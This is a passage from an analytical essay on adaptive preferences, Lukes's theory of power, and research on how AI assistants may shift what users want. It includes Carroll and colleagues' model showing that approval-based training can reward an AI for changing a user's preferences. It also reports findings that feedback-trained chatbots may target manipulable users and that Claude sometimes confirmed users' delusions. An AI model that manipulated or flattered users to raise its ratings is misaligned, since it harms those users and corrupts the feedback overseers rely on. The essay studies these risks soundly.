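An annual survey in the invented town might produce an average satisfaction score of about 7 for all sixty years, probably with dips after a flood or a sharp tax rise. If regret lowered the retired councillor's score from 7 to 4, the average across 40,000 residents would fall by less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

The steady average could hide a real decline. Suppose residents' underlying satisfaction falls gradually from 7 to 5.6, while their ideas of the best and worst possible lives both slip by 1.4 points. The score remains 7. If the town also asks every five years how satisfied people were five years before, each of the twelve surveys covers a fall of only about 0.12 points. Prati and Senik estimate that people remember their past satisfaction as lower than it was by the same amount, so residents would on average report no change.

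Researchers could correct for that error, but small uncertainties add up over twelve surveys. Prati and Senik put memory error at 0.06 to 0.17 points, so the reconstructed decline could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2 points. Researchers would also need pollsters to keep asking people about their past lives. Gallup removed its question about life five years earlier from its World Poll in 2009 and restored it only in 2023.

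Even perfectly corrected survey answers would measure only satisfaction. If better roads and lower taxes fully made up for the council's lost influence, underlying satisfaction would not have fallen, and the survey would correctly show no change. Whether happiness is all that matters is an ethical question. Measuring influence requires survey questions that ask about it directly.

Asking people how much say they have helps, but the standard they judge by can shift too. Gary King and colleagues (2004) found that people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same invented characters, who had differing amounts of say. When they compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of these characters, the order reversed. The town could use this method by asking residents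 every decade to rate the same few imaginary councils, described in exactly the same words each time.

| Question to add | What it could help detect | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How satisfied were you five years ago, on today's scale? | A change in how people use the scale | Poor memory, or a decline too slow to notice |
| How much say do residents have in what the council decides? | A loss of influence that people perceive | Younger residents may think choosing from three options is a lot of say |
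| How much say do residents have in each of these imaginary councils? | A change in what people count as having a say | People may read the same description differently after decades |
| How much does it matter to you who draws up the council's plans? | A change in what people care about | Not caring may be a result of the loss |
| Did the council reject any recommendation last year? | Ignorance, if researchers compare the answers with the minutes | The minutes omit options that the system never presented |

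The town should also publish the answers by age, because an average would hide any disagreement between older and younger residents. By the sixtieth year, only residents aged about 80 or older could have voted for the council that bought the system, so the town would have to start asking long before then.

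## When a preference counts as adapted to a loss

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes because their options have narrowed. A resident who says she does not care who draws up the council's plans may never have cared, but if she stopped caring because the council could no longer draw them up, her preference is adaptive. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum cite such preferences as a reason to judge people's lives by their opportunities rather than their contentment. But the idea is easy to abuse, because anyone can dismiss another person's contentment as adaptation.

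### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the idea its name. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster uses the fable against utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. If someone keeps the fox away from the grapes, these utilitarians will find no loss, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest is a weak justification for keeping them from him. If people always came to want whatever they were given, every policy would satisfy them equally well, and their wants would be no help in choosing between policies.

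On Elster's account, the fox stops wanting grapes because a drive it is unaware of brings its wants into line with what it can get. A woman who can't afford to travel might instead deliberately take up local history so that she stops longing to visit Peru. Elster calls this character planning and thinks better of it than of the fox's adjustment, because she knows what she is doing. But he doubts that people can do much of it, and in the book's preface he says he was once too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character.

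Precommitment is also different, because the person restricts her options to suit a preference she already has. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The fox, by contrast, changed what he wanted to suit his options. Someone who gives an AI system control of her savings to stop herself gambling is like Ulysses. She may be glad that she can't get at the money, but she was against gambling it before she gave up control.

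### Whether the preference would return

People also change their preferences by learning. Elster separates this from adaptation by asking whether the old preference would return if the option became available again. A woman who moves from the country to a city may come to prefer city life because she now knows what both are like, and she will probably still prefer it if she has to move back. If she just likes wherever she lives, her preference will change back when she moves. By this test the fox has adapted, since he jumps for the grapes once they come within reach.

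Elster's test gives the wrong answer for some people whose preferences really have changed under pressure. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) discusses the bank employees taken hostage by robbers in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with the robbers. Some hostages defended their captors even after they were free, and Ehnmark later said that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". If Baber is right about them, captivity changed what they wanted and the change lasted after their release, so Elster's test would count it as learning.

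A change in preference can also be reversible without being adaptation in Elster's sense. Baber, who is on a diet, has trained herself to walk past the cheese counter and no longer craves cheese. If cheese stopped making her gain weight, she would buy it at once. Her indifference is as reversible as the fox's, but she produced it deliberately. She also denies that the fox's preference ever changed. In her view, he was ready to jump for the grapes all along and only misjudged what he would do if he could reach them.

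Elster's definition covers preferences that people form under a restriction as well as those they change because of one. People in the first group have no earlier preference to return to. The young councillor never wanted to draft budgets. If the town offered her the chance and she declined, we would not know whether the restriction had shaped her preference or she would have disliked drafting anyway.

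Lost skills cause a further problem. If the town restored the council's right to draft its own budget, no councillor would know how to draft one, so even a councillor who would love to have the skill would be sensible to refuse. A fair test would have to include training, but months of training might change what the councillors want.

### Choices, beliefs, desires and values

Part of the difficulty is that "preference" covers several things. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), an article in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, proposes replacing the word with "choices", "beliefs", "desires" and "values". The article is about people who run aid programmes and have to decide whether to intervene in someone's life, but the distinction is just as useful for people who rely on AI.

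Suppose Joan, who is 50, lets an AI system make all her financial decisions. It pays her bills, chooses her insurance and invests her savings. Six years ago her bank stopped offering accounts that customers manage themselves. A few other banks still offer them, but for a high fee. Joan used to enjoy managing her money, and she now says she prefers to leave it to the system. The table shows what might have changed.

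| What has adapted | Joan's position | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice | She would rather run her own account but doesn't think it is worth the fee | A lower fee |
| Her belief | She thinks she was always bad with money, although she managed it well | Looking at her old bank statements |
| Her desire | She knows she managed well but no longer feels any wish to do it | Perhaps a few months of doing it again |
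| Her values | She thinks it is vain to want control of one's own money, and she teaches her children so | Possibly nothing |

Joan could be in more than one of these positions, and each could lead to the next. She might first avoid the fee, then decide that she had never been much good with money, then lose interest, and finally disapprove of people who insist on doing it themselves.

The fox likes sweet fruit as much as ever but wrongly believes these grapes are sour, so tasting one could correct him. If Joan's choice is the only thing that has adapted, she isn't wrong about anything. Lecturing her about the value of independence would insult her, and she would still have to pay the fee.

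Adapted values are the hardest to deal with. According to the *Hypatia* article, values are so central to people's sense of who they are that trying to change them is likely to cause distress and inner conflict, and may leave people less able to act for themselves. Some communities also hold certain values sacred, and their members regard even weighing such a value against something else as a violation. Anyone who wants to intervene has to consider these harms, even if the value began as an adjustment to a loss. If Joan's children grow up thinking that it is vain to manage one's own money, they will have learned this value from her, not from any loss of their own.

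### Why adapting can be reasonable

Elster opens his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which ends with the question of whether the fox didn't do better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. He can't reach them, and pining for them would only make him miserable.

Donald Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many preferences others have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Everyone adjusts to what is possible. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014) recounts Nussbaum's example of a child who wants to fly like a bird and is better off giving up the wish. Adults give up hopes of becoming the world's best opera singer, often without noticing, and nobody thinks their later careers are a mistake for that reason. So the lack of awareness that Elster objected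 to in the fox can't by itself make a preference defective.

Bruckner separates rational adapted preferences from irrational ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The doctor in the invented town, who approves of the AI system after reading the old minutes, would do well by this standard. But people may judge their preferences by standards that have also adapted. If Joan's values have changed, she will endorse her lack of interest in money when she reflects on it, and more reflection may only make her more certain.

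*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies another mistake, in which some people support a new preference with their old reasons but change what those reasons mean. For example, Joan might always have said that she wanted to be in control of her money. If she now says that the AI system gives her control, but means that her bills get paid on time, her reasoning sounds consistent only because she is using the word differently.

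Baber's defence concerns people with few good options. She reinterprets the cases of women whom Nussbaum met in India and described as having adapted to deprivation. One of them, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln for very low pay and did not protest. Nussbaum thought Jayamma had no sense of being wronged. Baber thinks Jayamma would have taken a better job immediately, but had seen what women like her could expect and saw no point in being angry about it.

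Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She wanted a home without beatings, but she reasonably believed that her only alternative to living with him was having no home at all, which she thought was worse. When her family unexpectedly took her back, she left him. Baber concludes that Vasanti never wanted the abuse and was making the best choice she thought she had. Villagers in Andhra Pradesh who had put up with dirty water began to demand clean water after a government programme. Baber argues that they had wanted it all along and had now learned that they might get it.

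Vasanti's departure is good evidence for this reading. Jayamma's case is less certain, because Baber has to guess at what Jayamma thought, which is what she accuses Nussbaum of doing. Baber also makes adaptation rare partly by defining a preference as what someone would choose after due deliberation with all the relevant information. Under this definition, a woman who has lost all desire for something can still prefer it. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves open how we could find out what a contented person would choose if she knew more.

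Outsiders often attribute disabled people's high ratings of their own lives to adaptation. Elizabeth Barnes raised perhaps the most serious objection to the label "adaptive preference" in "Disability and Adaptive Preference" (2009). Barnes was criticizing Nussbaum, who identifies adaptive preferences by their content, as preferences for things people should not prefer. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) sets out the objection. If physical disability is by definition the lack of a basic good, then on Nussbaum's theory a disabled person's preference for her life as it is must be unreliable, and what she says about it will not count.

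Ignoring a disabled person who says she is content is insulting, and it discards the best evidence, because she knows what her life is like and the people correcting her usually don't. If outsiders treat her complaints as proof that disability is bad and her contentment as proof that she has adapted, nothing she could say would count against their view. Critics of AI could make the same mistake if they accept users' complaints as evidence of harm but treat users' satisfaction as a sign that they have adapted to a loss.

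Begon accepts much of this criticism but thinks it confuses two questions: whether a preference is a good guide to what is good for a person, and whether it is a good guide to what others owe her. A mother who goes short of food so that her children can eat may be rational and know her own interests, but it doesn't follow that she is entitled to less food than someone who complains. Similarly, Joan's bank might owe its customers the chance to run their own accounts even if she is rational and right that she is happier letting the AI system manage her money.

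### Whether the history of a preference matters

In "Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring" (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that being adaptive never makes a preference objectionable, and that when an adaptive preference is objectionable, something else about it explains why.

In each of these cases, we can explain what is wrong, or why nothing is, without mentioning adaptation. The fox's preference rests on a false belief, which would be just as false if a crow had told him the grapes were sour. Vasanti's marriage was bad for her because her husband beat her, and it would have been as bad if she had chosen it from a hundred others. An unjust restriction on people's options is unjust whether they adapt to it or stay angry. The child who no longer wants to fly has adapted, but has no false belief, is not worse off for it and has suffered no injustice.

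A harder case involves two people who want the same thing and differ only in how they came to want it. Suppose Joan's desire has adapted but her beliefs are accurate. Peter also lets an AI system manage his money, but he always hated managing it himself and handed everything over while self-run accounts were still cheap. Both get good results, give the same reasons, and would now turn down a free self-run account. Elster's test wouldn't distinguish them, because Joan's old preference does not return.

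On Dorsey's view, Joan's preference is no worse than Peter's. That seems right as a judgment about how well the arrangement suits them now. It would be odd to tell Joan that her life is going worse than Peter's when the only difference is that she once enjoyed doing her accounts.

But their histories affect what we can learn from what they say. Peter chose the AI system when he could easily have done without it, so his choice is some evidence that it suits people like him. Joan came to like what her bank left her with. If the bank had withdrawn the AI system instead, she might have become just as attached to running her own account.

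Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before asking anyone, we think there is a 50% chance that the system suits a given customer. People who chose freely, like Peter, say they prefer it 80% of the time if it suits them and 20% of the time if it does not. When one of them says so, the chance that it suits him rises to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If people adapt completely to an arrangement, so that 90% say they prefer it whether or not it suits them, a person's saying so doesn't change the chance that it suits them. If that chance was 50% beforehand, it stays at 50%. If adaptation is only partial, so that 90% of those it suits and 60% of those it doesn't say they prefer it, the chance rises from 50% to 60%.

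Adaptation can make a person's approval worthless as evidence that the system suits her, but it can't make her approval evidence of harm. This holds in all of these cases, so we would need some other reason to think that Joan is worse off.

This also preserves Elster's original point. The bank can't defend withdrawing self-run accounts by citing Joan's present satisfaction, because she would probably have been satisfied whatever it withdrew. Dorsey could reply that her approval is useless to the bank because she would have approved anyway, not because she adapted, and that it would be equally useless if a hypnotist had produced it. The reply seems correct, but narrowed options are a common cause of such approval and are often easier to discover than what someone would otherwise have wanted. Some philosophers also think that a preference with the wrong history isn't fully the person's own,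 in which case history matters for a reason this argument leaves out.

Calling a preference "adaptive" is therefore a reason to investigate it, and doesn't by itself show that we should discount it. In the town, investigating could mean asking the shopkeeper whether he cared about the council's plans when he was younger, and showing the young councillor the archive before asking her again. The doctor has already seen the archive, and if she has also considered what the council might do with trained officers, we should take her approval at face value unless someone can point to a specific mistake. The investigation should also cover who narrowed the options and what they gained. The town's councillors let the drafting officers go only to save money, but a company or a government might deliberately narrow people's options so that they stop wanting what they have lost.

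## How power can shape what people want, and how AI systems could

A company that narrows people's options meets less resistance if they stop wanting what it took away. The social theorist Steven Lukes put this possibility at the centre of *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded 2005). He thought most political scientists had missed the most effective kind of power because it leaves no conflict to observe.

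### Lukes's three dimensions of power

The first of Lukes's three dimensions of power is winning open conflicts. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied political decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, and judged who had power by who got their way when people disagreed. In the invented town, this would mean counting how often each councillor is on the winning side of a vote.

The second is keeping issues off the agenda. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that a group can be powerful without winning any votes if it can stop awkward questions from being put to a vote. The town's AI system has the same effect when it discards a site for the new school before the councillors see it.

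In both cases someone has a grievance, even if nobody hears it. Lukes's third dimension of power prevents grievances from forming by shaping what people want.

This is hard to prove, because a researcher has to show that people would have wanted something else. Lukes relied partly on comparisons between similar places, such as Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, waited until 1962. The company had hardly needed to say anything. The comparison is good evidence that a dominant employer can keep an issue off the political agenda, but weaker evidence that the people of Gary didn't mind the smoke.

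### A quiet valley in Appalachia

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa applied Lukes's theory to a coal valley on the Tennessee-Kentucky border. A British-owned company had bought most of the land around 1890. The coal made money for distant owners, while the residents stayed poor for decades and seldom protested.

Gaventa found all three dimensions of power at work. The company and its local allies usually won open disputes. People then stopped raising complaints because they could lose their jobs and their company houses. Gaventa argued that repeated defeat eventually affected what people could imagine wanting. The newcomers had also presented industry as progress and mountain life as backward, and some residents came to share that view.

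In 1969, a reformer challenged the president of the miners' union, which had badly neglected the valley. The local miners voted heavily for the president. They might have been loyal to him, but they might also have feared for their pensions, which the union controlled.

In the 1970s, residents began to organise with outside help and challenged the company over land and taxes. Gaventa took this as a sign that their earlier quiet had not been free consent. But people who had wanted change all along would also have organised once it became safer.

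### Scott's reply

The political scientist James Scott made this objection in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He argued that powerless people usually know they are being wronged but hide this from anyone who could punish them. They defer in public and complain among themselves.

Scott had seen this in a Malaysian rice village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters took away much of the paid work of the poor. Poor villagers remained polite to the farmers who hired the machines, but in private they were bitter, and some people sabotaged the harvesters. A visitor who attended only public events would have thought the village accepted mechanisation.

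Scott conceded that people might come to believe their subordination was justified if they were isolated from one another and closely watched, and so had nowhere to share complaints. Someone who confides mainly in a chatbot, on a service that stores the conversations, is partly in that situation.

In 2005, Lukes replied that the same people can resist some things and sincerely accept others. That seems right, since Scott's village shows that quiet can hide dissent but not that it always does. The two explanations predict different evidence:

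| Evidence | If people are hiding dissent | If power has shaped what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Private talk among equals | Detailed complaints that nobody makes in public | The same acceptance as in public |
| Small acts that are hard to trace | Sabotage, pilfering and slow work | Few such acts |
| Anonymous surveys | More criticism than in named ones | About the same answers |
| A sudden loss of control by the powerful | Demands within days, already worked out | Demands that take months or years to form, if they form at all |

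A list experiment is one way to get anonymous answers. Researchers show half the residents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "The AI system has too much say". Residents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40% agree with the added statement, although no individual has revealed a view.

If this survey found no hidden dissent, that would not prove that anyone had shaped the residents' wants, because they might never have cared who wrote the budget. To rule that out, researchers would need records of what residents wanted before the town bought the system, or a comparison with a similar town that never bought one.

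### Whether this power needs someone who intends it

In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer wants to shoot whoever is responsible for evicting him. The tractor driver sent to knock down his house explains that he takes orders from the bank, which takes orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot. Clarissa Hayward and Lukes discussed this problem in a 2008 dialogue. Hayward argued that social structures can constrain people even when no one is responsible. Lukes reserved the word "power" for cases in which someone could have acted differently, whether or not they intended the result.

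On Lukes's view, a company that trains an AI system to please its users could have power over their wants without meaning to, because it could have checked whether the training changed those wants. The case is less clear in a market where any company that checked would go out of business. The dispute is mostly about whom to blame, because the users' wants change either way. Intention still matters for detection, because investigators can look for evidence of a plan in a company's emails, but if nobody planned anything, they will have to measure whether the users' wants have changed.

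### Why training on approval can reward changing the user

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. Training aims to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average. The reward function, which sets the reward for each step, normally stays fixed.

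Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change with the person. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the actions open to the AI system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the action;
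- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value of a step as judged by a person in cognitive state θ.

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which a person judges it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would become a believer and want more. No policy is best by both his original and his new standards. They call such a case normatively ambiguous. The mathematics can't resolve it, because the same numbers could describe a teacher who gets a reluctant pupil to love music.

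Suppose Maria uses an AI assistant for ten steps and at first wants to make her own decisions. The assistant earns 0.6 points of approval per step for serving that wish, because explaining the options takes up her time. If she wanted to delegate, it would earn 0.9 points per step. The assistant can make her want to delegate at the start, but it loses 1 point once for doing so, perhaps because Maria is irritated at first.

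Leaving her as she is earns 10 × 0.6 = 6

Changing her earns 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8

Training on total approval therefore favours changing Maria. But suppose that, by her original wish, each step of delegation is worth only 0.2. Changing her is then worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, or 1 after subtracting the initial loss, while leaving her alone is worth 6.

The assistant doesn't need to intend anything about Maria's wishes. If it happens to try a policy that changes her, training will strengthen that policy because it produces a higher total. No one has to lie to her either, and by the end she may sincerely say that the assistant has never been better.

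Changing Maria earns less approval than leaving her alone over three steps (1.7 against 1.8), but more over four (2.6 against 2.4). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change. If the average approval after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every policy that maximises approval over a long enough period will change the person.

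### Which preferences should be the standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a problem with each.

| Standard | Main trouble | Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Favours changing people so that they are easier to satisfy | Change her |
| Final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to the change | Change her |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people into wishes they would have outgrown, and make their later selves miserable | Leave her |
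| Preferences people would have had without the AI system | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still favour harmful influence | Leave her, if she would have kept her wish |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May prevent the system from doing anything useful | Leave her |
| Present preferences, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm, as with clickbait, and makes the system less capable | Leave her |
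| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct | Depends on the choice |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must favour the system over doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes | Leave her, if her original wish values having no assistant at more than 1 |

A standard based on initial preferences protects Maria only because she starts out wanting to decide for herself. A child who grows up with the assistant might start out wanting to delegate, and by the same standard the assistant should keep her that way.

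Systems that recommend videos or posts come close to the first standard when their developers train them to maximise clicks over time. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to using final preferences, since people judge an answer after reading it, but they acknowledge the match is approximate. If the raters see only short exchanges, training won't reward the system for changing what people want in ways that take months to improve its ratings. The risk would grow if companies trained on long-term approval or on how many users stay.

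*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues more generally that a system trained in this way, without other constraints, probably has an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) tests this with simulated users. Its results suggest that training may produce manipulation aimed at users whose feedback a system can exploit, even if there are very few of them. The results don't show how often real chatbots do this, but *Who's in Charge?* found that real users tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations more highly.

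### Changing opinions on an issue

AI systems can change people's opinions in the short term. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

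The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the change.

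In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the effect faded faster. Democrats who spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think felt warmer towards Republicans, but most of the gain was gone a week later. People's opinions also don't reliably predict their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst at getting them to act.

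### Changing what people value

Persuading someone to support a policy doesn't change what she wants from life. The evidence on lasting changes in values is much thinner.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot with secret instructions then discussed some of the acts with them. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the average was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned.

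The title overstates the findings. People re-rated the same scenarios they had discussed, and their views on punishment changed much less consistently. The chatbot also argued for leniency when the first rating was high and strictness when it was low, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation, but a larger study should assign the direction of the chatbot's argument at random.

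Lasting changes from conversations with AI can be welcome. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that conversations with an AI system moderately increased participants' intellectual humility, with no sign of the effect fading after two weeks.

In the study closest to Maria's case, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers had told the AI only to be supportive and had not asked it to make people prefer AI.

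But about two-thirds of participants had chosen the AI before talking to anyone. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. People seem to want more of whichever they have recently tried, human or AI. If AI is always available and human company is not, this could still move a population steadily towards AI. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily. Their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

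Ordinary use of AI systems may affect people more than deliberate personalisation does. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people seek advice from language models over five days. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, whether or not the model was personalised.

There is also evidence that preferences can stay stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed people from 2023 to 2025, while the share using language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. Participants may have been inclined to agree with their earlier selves, and the statements were about AI's behaviour rather than their own lives. Even so, heavy use does not seem to have overturned what they wanted from AI.

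None of these studies tested whether people who delegate more come to care less about deciding for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined which tasks people would hand to AI agents. But it used hypothetical cases, and it does not show whether people would keep the same limits after delegation had gone well.

### Constraints on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will change people's preferences whatever their designers do, so designers should govern the change. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and treat the presentation of options as a separate source of influence from the AI's own actions. An AI system would then promote a person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, within five constraints:

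- it does not create too much conflict between the person's wants, goals, identity and values;
- the person, looking back at the end, does not regret what happened;
- the system does not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been;
- it does not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate;
- when it is unsure what the person wants, it keeps the person's future options open.

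Maria's case shows how much depends on the limit on influence. By the end she has no regrets, because the constraint evaluates events using her changed preferences. If she has come to see herself as someone who delegates, she has no inner conflict, and she need not believe anything false. Keeping her options open would help only if the system were unsure what she wanted, but by then she would be telling it directly.

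The limit on influence could protect her, but someone has to set it. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring at each step how far a person's expected preferences are from what they would be under a comparison policy, then capping both the distance at any step and the sum over all steps. The per-step cap is meant to limit speed, but as written it limits distance, so it would allow a sudden jump within the cap. The sum also keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, even if the change is small and good for her. For example, a distance of 0.2 that lasts 100 steps adds up to 20.

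Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a starting point and leave the measures, limits and comparison policy open. They recognise that comparing people with how they would have been without the system is a poor guide if their preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest, for example, comparing an AI tutor with a human one.

That comparison works while there are still human tutors. If designers instead compared each new AI system with the last one, everyone's preferences could drift far even if every system stayed within its limit.

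## What AI users and the public notice, approve of and regret so far

Experiments can show that a chatbot changes people's minds, but not how often this goes wrong in ordinary use or whether it bothers them. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic or her actions conflict with her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first when she cares more about the trees, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

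Situational disempowerment concerns one person in one situation, and the researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen whether or not situational disempowerment is common. The doctor in the invented town knows the facts and votes for what she believes in, so she isn't situationally disempowered, even though the town has lost influence over its own affairs. The researchers also argue that losing a skill doesn't have to disempower anyone.

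The researchers could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. If a user asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the answer, there is potential for a distorted value judgement, even if she would have reached the same conclusion alone. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

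| What may be distorted | An example of severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

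Severe cases were rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use.

These figures are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a one-level difference could mean rating a "mild" conversation as "moderate", which would affect the 8% figure. The initial filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

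Anthropic studied its own product with its own models, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. Two of the four authors worked there at the time, and the company has an interest in low numbers. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and might be inclined to expect high ones. The rating instructions are public, so other companies could repeat the analysis.

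### Regretted messages and unregretted beliefs

The 0.048% in the table is about 720 conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and many of these users had acted on it. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most said they still believed it rather than expressing regret. The 0.018% is about 270 conversations in which users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. These users often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

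Differences in feedback plausibly explain this. Someone who sends the wrong message may find out within the hour, when the other person replies angrily or blocks her. Someone who believes in a false conspiracy may get no such correction, and can treat almost anything that happens next as confirmation.

But the contrast also comes partly from the method. Because a transcript doesn't usually show that a message conflicted with the sender's values unless she says so, the researchers relied heavily on expressions of regret to identify such cases. For beliefs, they could look for actions based on something false. A woman who was happy with a message that misrepresented her would not appear in the 270. We can't learn from the study what proportion of people regret letting Claude speak for them.

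It does give evidence that some people adopt false beliefs with an AI system's encouragement, are harmed as a result and don't regret it. But "most" comes from AI-written summaries of groups of conversations rather than a measured percentage, and Sharma and colleagues found that such summaries did not always match the transcripts.

The study found no confirmed distortions of value judgements, which is what we would expect whether or not any occurred. A distortion would be confirmed only if the user told Claude, in the same conversation, that her new values weren't really hers.

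If researchers count only the harm that people report, growing acceptance of a harm could also look like a decline in it. Suppose 1,000 people send AI-written messages that misrepresent them, 400 regret it, and a quarter of those tell the AI system. Researchers will count 100 cases. If people later get used to such messages, so that only 100 in 1,000 regret them and a quarter of those still tell the AI system, researchers will count 25 cases, even though just as many people are sending messages that misrepresent them.

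### What users' ratings reward

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently already adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, but low ratings were to be expected there because the researchers had often identified those cases by the users' regret. The researchers also could not know how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer.

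The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, particularly from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or they may have sent in fewer complaints as the models made fewer basic mistakes, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. The data aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

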